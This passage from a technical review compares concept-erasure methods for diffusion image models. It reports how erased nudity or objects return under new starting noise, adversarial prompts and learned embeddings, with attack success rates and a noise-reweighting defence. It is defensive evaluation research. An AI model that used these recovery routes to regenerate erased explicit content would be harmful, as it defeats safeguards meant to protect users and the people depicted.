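The result in *UnHype*, which comes from the STEREO paper, needs another explanation. The prompts are fewer and seem easier for ESD, which produces nudity only 3.15% of the time without an attack. A stricter detector could have the same effect. Kim and colleagues and *UnHype* both use NudeNet, but neither states the confidence threshold for its attack test. *UnHype* uses 0.6 when it counts exposed body parts.

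The *UnHype* table may also have errors. Six of its ten ASRs under UnlearnDiffAtk, including AdvUnlearn's 3.40%, don't correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 95. RACE's 30.68% and AdvUnlearn's 3.40% would both fit 88 prompts, so the total may vary between methods. ESD and UCE have identical FIDs and CLIP scores in that table, though their scores differ elsewhere in the paper.

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* shows how much the choice of detector can matter. The researchers generated 4,000 images per method from ordinary prompts and reported results from two nudity detectors, NudeNet and Open-NSFW2:

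| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by Open-NSFW2 |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 212 | 510 |
| ACE | 227 | 491 |
| Receler | 251 | 693 |
| Adversarial preservation | 395 | 1,142 |

Open-NSFW2 flags two to three times as many images as NudeNet, but only ESD and ACE swap places in the ranking. A ranking within one table is therefore more reliable than a comparison of ASRs from different papers.

### Changing only the starting noise

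A prompt that seems safe with one starting noise may produce the target with another. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, from September 2026, tests this without optimising the prompt or the noise, so any user who can generate a second image can do the same.

The researchers took 200 nudity prompts from Six-CD, a benchmark for concept removal. They generated one image per prompt from a fixed starting noise, then 20 more per prompt from different starting noises. They measured re-emergence as the share of new images that showed nudity, counting only prompts whose first image had shown none. The share was 7% for ESD, 12% for Receler, 25% for adversarial preservation and 31% for SAFREE.

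The fixed-noise test estimates the average failure rate quite well. ESD failed on 14% of the prompts with one starting noise and on 12.75% of the images with 20 starting noises. The paper calls the test a safety illusion, which applies to individual prompts, because one clean image doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

The paper's explanation is that standard training spends most of its updates on starting noises that no longer produce the target. Its method, Adaptive Noise Sampling, concentrates on those that still do. Let $A(z_T)$ be a detector's confidence that the image generated from noise $z_T$ shows the target. The ideal training distribution would be

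$$U(z_T)=\frac{A(z_T)}{Z}\,\mathcal{N}(z_T;0,I), \qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{z_T\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}[A(z_T)].$$

Nobody can sample from $U$ directly, but weighting ordinary samples gives the same average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_T\sim U}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{z_T\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[\frac{A(z_T)}{Z}\,\ell\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of whichever erasure method the researchers want to improve. Each update has four steps:

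1. Generate images from $N=20$ random starting noises with the current model.
2. Score each image with a detector, which for nudity is NudeNet.
3. Give image $i$ the weight $w_i=A_i/(\bar A+\kappa)$, where $\bar A$ is the average of the 20 scores and $\kappa=10^{-4}$ prevents division by zero.
4. Keep the four images with the highest weights, add noise to them at random timesteps, and update the model on their weighted losses.

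Suppose two images score 0.9, two score 0.4 and the other 16 score 0.025. The average is 0.15, and dividing each score by it gives weights of about 6, 2.7 and 0.17. The top four images carry 87% of the total weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. This weighting is an inner search by sampling, since it picks out the worst few of 20 random draws rather than following a gradient.

For each of four erasure methods, the researchers trained one model with standard sampling and another with adaptive sampling, using the same loss, then ran the same tests on both. The main nudity results use Open-NSFW2 as the detector, so a model couldn't score well just by producing nudity that NudeNet fails to detect. Each cell below gives the figure for standard sampling first and adaptive sampling second.

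| Method | Failures in 4,000 images | Re-emergence | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 7% → 2% | 45.68% → 35.55% | 76.35% → 23.28% |
| Adversarial preservation | 1,142 → 638 | 25% → 10% | 53.13% → 32.38% | 21.74% → 15.58% |
| Receler | 693 → 326 | 12% → 6% | 1.38% → 0.43% | 19.14% → 11.88% |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 4% → 0.5% | 0.20% → 0.00% | 2.81% → 2.42% |

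Adaptive sampling improves every result, and human judgements of 2,000 images per method support this. Five annotators found nudity in 480 of ESD's images with standard sampling and 55 with adaptive sampling. For Receler, the number fell from 660 to 435.

The pairs aren't perfectly matched, because adaptive sampling reduces the number of updates as well as giving training access to a detector. Updates fall from 2,000 to 300 for adversarial preservation and from 2,000 to 500 for ACE. The total time still rises because each update requires 20 complete images. For ESD, it rises from about 4.5 to 7.5 hours on an A100.

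A small search gives most of the improvement. Generating four images per update and training on the worst one reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 265, compared with 201 when generating 20 images and keeping four.

The effect of adaptive sampling on other images depends on the method. On prompts without the explicit words, such as "a person" instead of "a nude person", it raised ESD's CLIP score from 0.2214 to 0.2230 and Receler's from 0.2372 to 0.2435. For adversarial preservation, the score fell slightly and FID rose from 16.70 to 17.75.

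Under Ring-A-Bell with standard sampling, adversarial preservation failed more often than ESD, so protecting retained concepts didn't make the model robust to adversarial prompts in this test. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, adversarial preservation failed less often, at 21.74% compared with 76.35% for ESD. But it also failed on 28.6% of the ordinary Six-CD images, and an optimised attack shouldn't do worse than no attack. The UnlearnDiffAtk test probably used easier prompts or a stricter detector, so its low rate is weak evidence of robustness.

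Adaptive sampling lowers UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD from 76.35% to 23.28%, which is surprising because it never trains on an adversarial prompt. Ring-A-Bell, which needs less access, still succeeds 35.55% of the time against the same model. Other researchers should reproduce the UnlearnDiffAtk result before anyone treats noise sampling as a substitute for searching over prompts.

Resistance to adversarial prompts doesn't guarantee resistance to new noise. Receler trains on adversarial prompts and almost completely withstands Ring-A-Bell, but under new noise, nudity re-emerges more often in its images than in ESD's. The experiment didn't include AdvUnlearn or RACE, so how often their erased concepts return under new noise is unknown.

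Training on random noise can also miss rare failures. With 300 updates, adversarial preservation trains on only 6,000 starting noises, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 draws would more likely than not be missed. The paper acknowledges that its results don't certify the removal of a concept.

### Removing a concept or blocking the route to it

An erased concept can come back from new noise or a learned embedding only if the model can still generate it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the target by any route. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how prompts steer generation, so the usual prompts no longer lead to the target, but the model can still produce it.

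Tests of the distinction covered ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using several probes. Some optimise the input, and another has the edited model finish an image that the original model began. This probe is for diagnosis, since an attacker who has the original model doesn't need the edited one.

Two of the tested methods, STEREO and RECE, search for inputs that make the model generate the target concept again. The table compares them with ESD-u and gradient ascent by the share of images in which a classifier detected the target. The last row instead gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

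| Probe | ESD-u | Gradient ascent | RECE | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 16.6% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Learned embedding | 31.8% | 0.6% | 58.2% | 6.3% |
| Extra noise during generation | 27.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| Image begun by the original model, 5 of 50 steps | 32.5% | 1.1% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Image begun by the original model, 10 of 50 steps | 36.9% | 3.2% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
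| Unrelated concepts | 70.4% | 52.2% | 71.7% | 52.8% |

RECE seems to block access to the target concept more than remove it. It resists UnlearnDiffAtk better than ESD-u does, but a learned embedding recovers the target more than half the time. When the original model starts an image of the target, RECE also completes it more often than ESD-u does. These results fit RECE's design, since it edits only the matrices through which text affects the image.

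STEREO comes closer to removal on most probes, although training on learned embeddings gives it an advantage on the test that uses them. But after the original model has taken ten steps, STEREO finishes the target in 21.2% of images, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent. Both methods damage unrelated concepts about equally, so general damage alone can't explain the difference. Training on embeddings apparently did not remove all of STEREO's ability to draw the target.

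A model's ability to finish an image is only indirect evidence that it retains the target concept. After ten steps, the image may already contain the target's outline, which a model could continue without a full concept of the target. A probe in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture has a similar problem. A classifier still recognised the target in over 60% of the images from every edited model, probably because the unmasked part still showed it. Inside the mask, the CLIP score for the target fell from 29.5 for the original model to 26.3 for RECE and 22.7 for STEREO, which again puts STEREO closer to removal.

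The images a model produces in place of an erased concept can also help show whether the edit removed the concept or only blocked it. Lu and colleagues expected removal to leave the prompt's guidance intact, so that the model would settle on a similar concept. Gradient ascent did often produce one consistent substitute as the edit became stronger, while ESD produced more varied images. They say this test can fail, because blocking can also lead to a consistent substitute.

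The two categories describe tendencies, and a method can show both. Lu and colleagues place neither STEREO nor Task Vector, another fine-tuning method, wholly in one category. Their averages can also hide exceptions. In some cases, extra noise during generation made a model produce a church again after STEREO or gradient ascent had erased the concept, even though UnlearnDiffAtk and a learned embedding had both failed to recover it.

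The experiments don't include AdvUnlearn or RACE. AdvUnlearn must work at least partly by blocking, because it never changes the UNet. RACE changes the UNet, so its design alone doesn't show whether it also relies on blocking.

### Transformer-based models

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose denoising network is a UNet. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers and flow matching. *UnHype* reports nudity removal on both v1.4 and FLUX.1 [dev], including a test of adversarial preservation on FLUX. The table gives the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images from 4,703 I2P prompts, without an attack:

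| Method | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 743 | 605 |
| ESD | 123 | 506 |
| MACE | 111 | 256 |
| Adversarial preservation | – | 386 |
| EraseAnything | – | 199 |
| UnHype | 8 | 32 |

The ESD-u version of ESD removes 83% of the detections on v1.4, but ESD removes only 16% on FLUX. Adversarial preservation removes more on FLUX, but still only 36%. It also lowers the CLIP score from 30.87 to 29.86 and raises FID from 21.32 to 22.30. EraseAnything, which was designed for flow-matching models, does better on all three measures.

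*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* also tests Adaptive Noise Sampling on both newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method reduced DUO's failures in 4,000 images by 25%, from 1,245 to 938. On FLUX.1 [dev], it reduced EraseAnything's failures by 30%, from 1,002 to 703, compared with 1,554 for the unedited model. The reductions on v1.4 were larger, ranging from 44% to 88%. The erasure methods also differ, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the smaller reductions on the newer models.

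These tests use ordinary prompts, so they measure erasure and sensitivity to noise but not resistance to an optimised attack. SAFREE has been tested against adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, but it has no adversarial objective.

Differences in guidance may be one reason ESD does poorly on FLUX. ESD's objective reverses the difference between a conditional and an unconditional prediction, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 computes both at every sampling step. According to *UnHype*, models like FLUX often use distilled guidance, which builds guidance into the network. With no separate unconditional prediction at each step, reversing that difference may have less effect on the final image. AdvUnlearn and RACE also use the ESD loss in their outer problem, so they could have the same problem even if their inner searches worked well.
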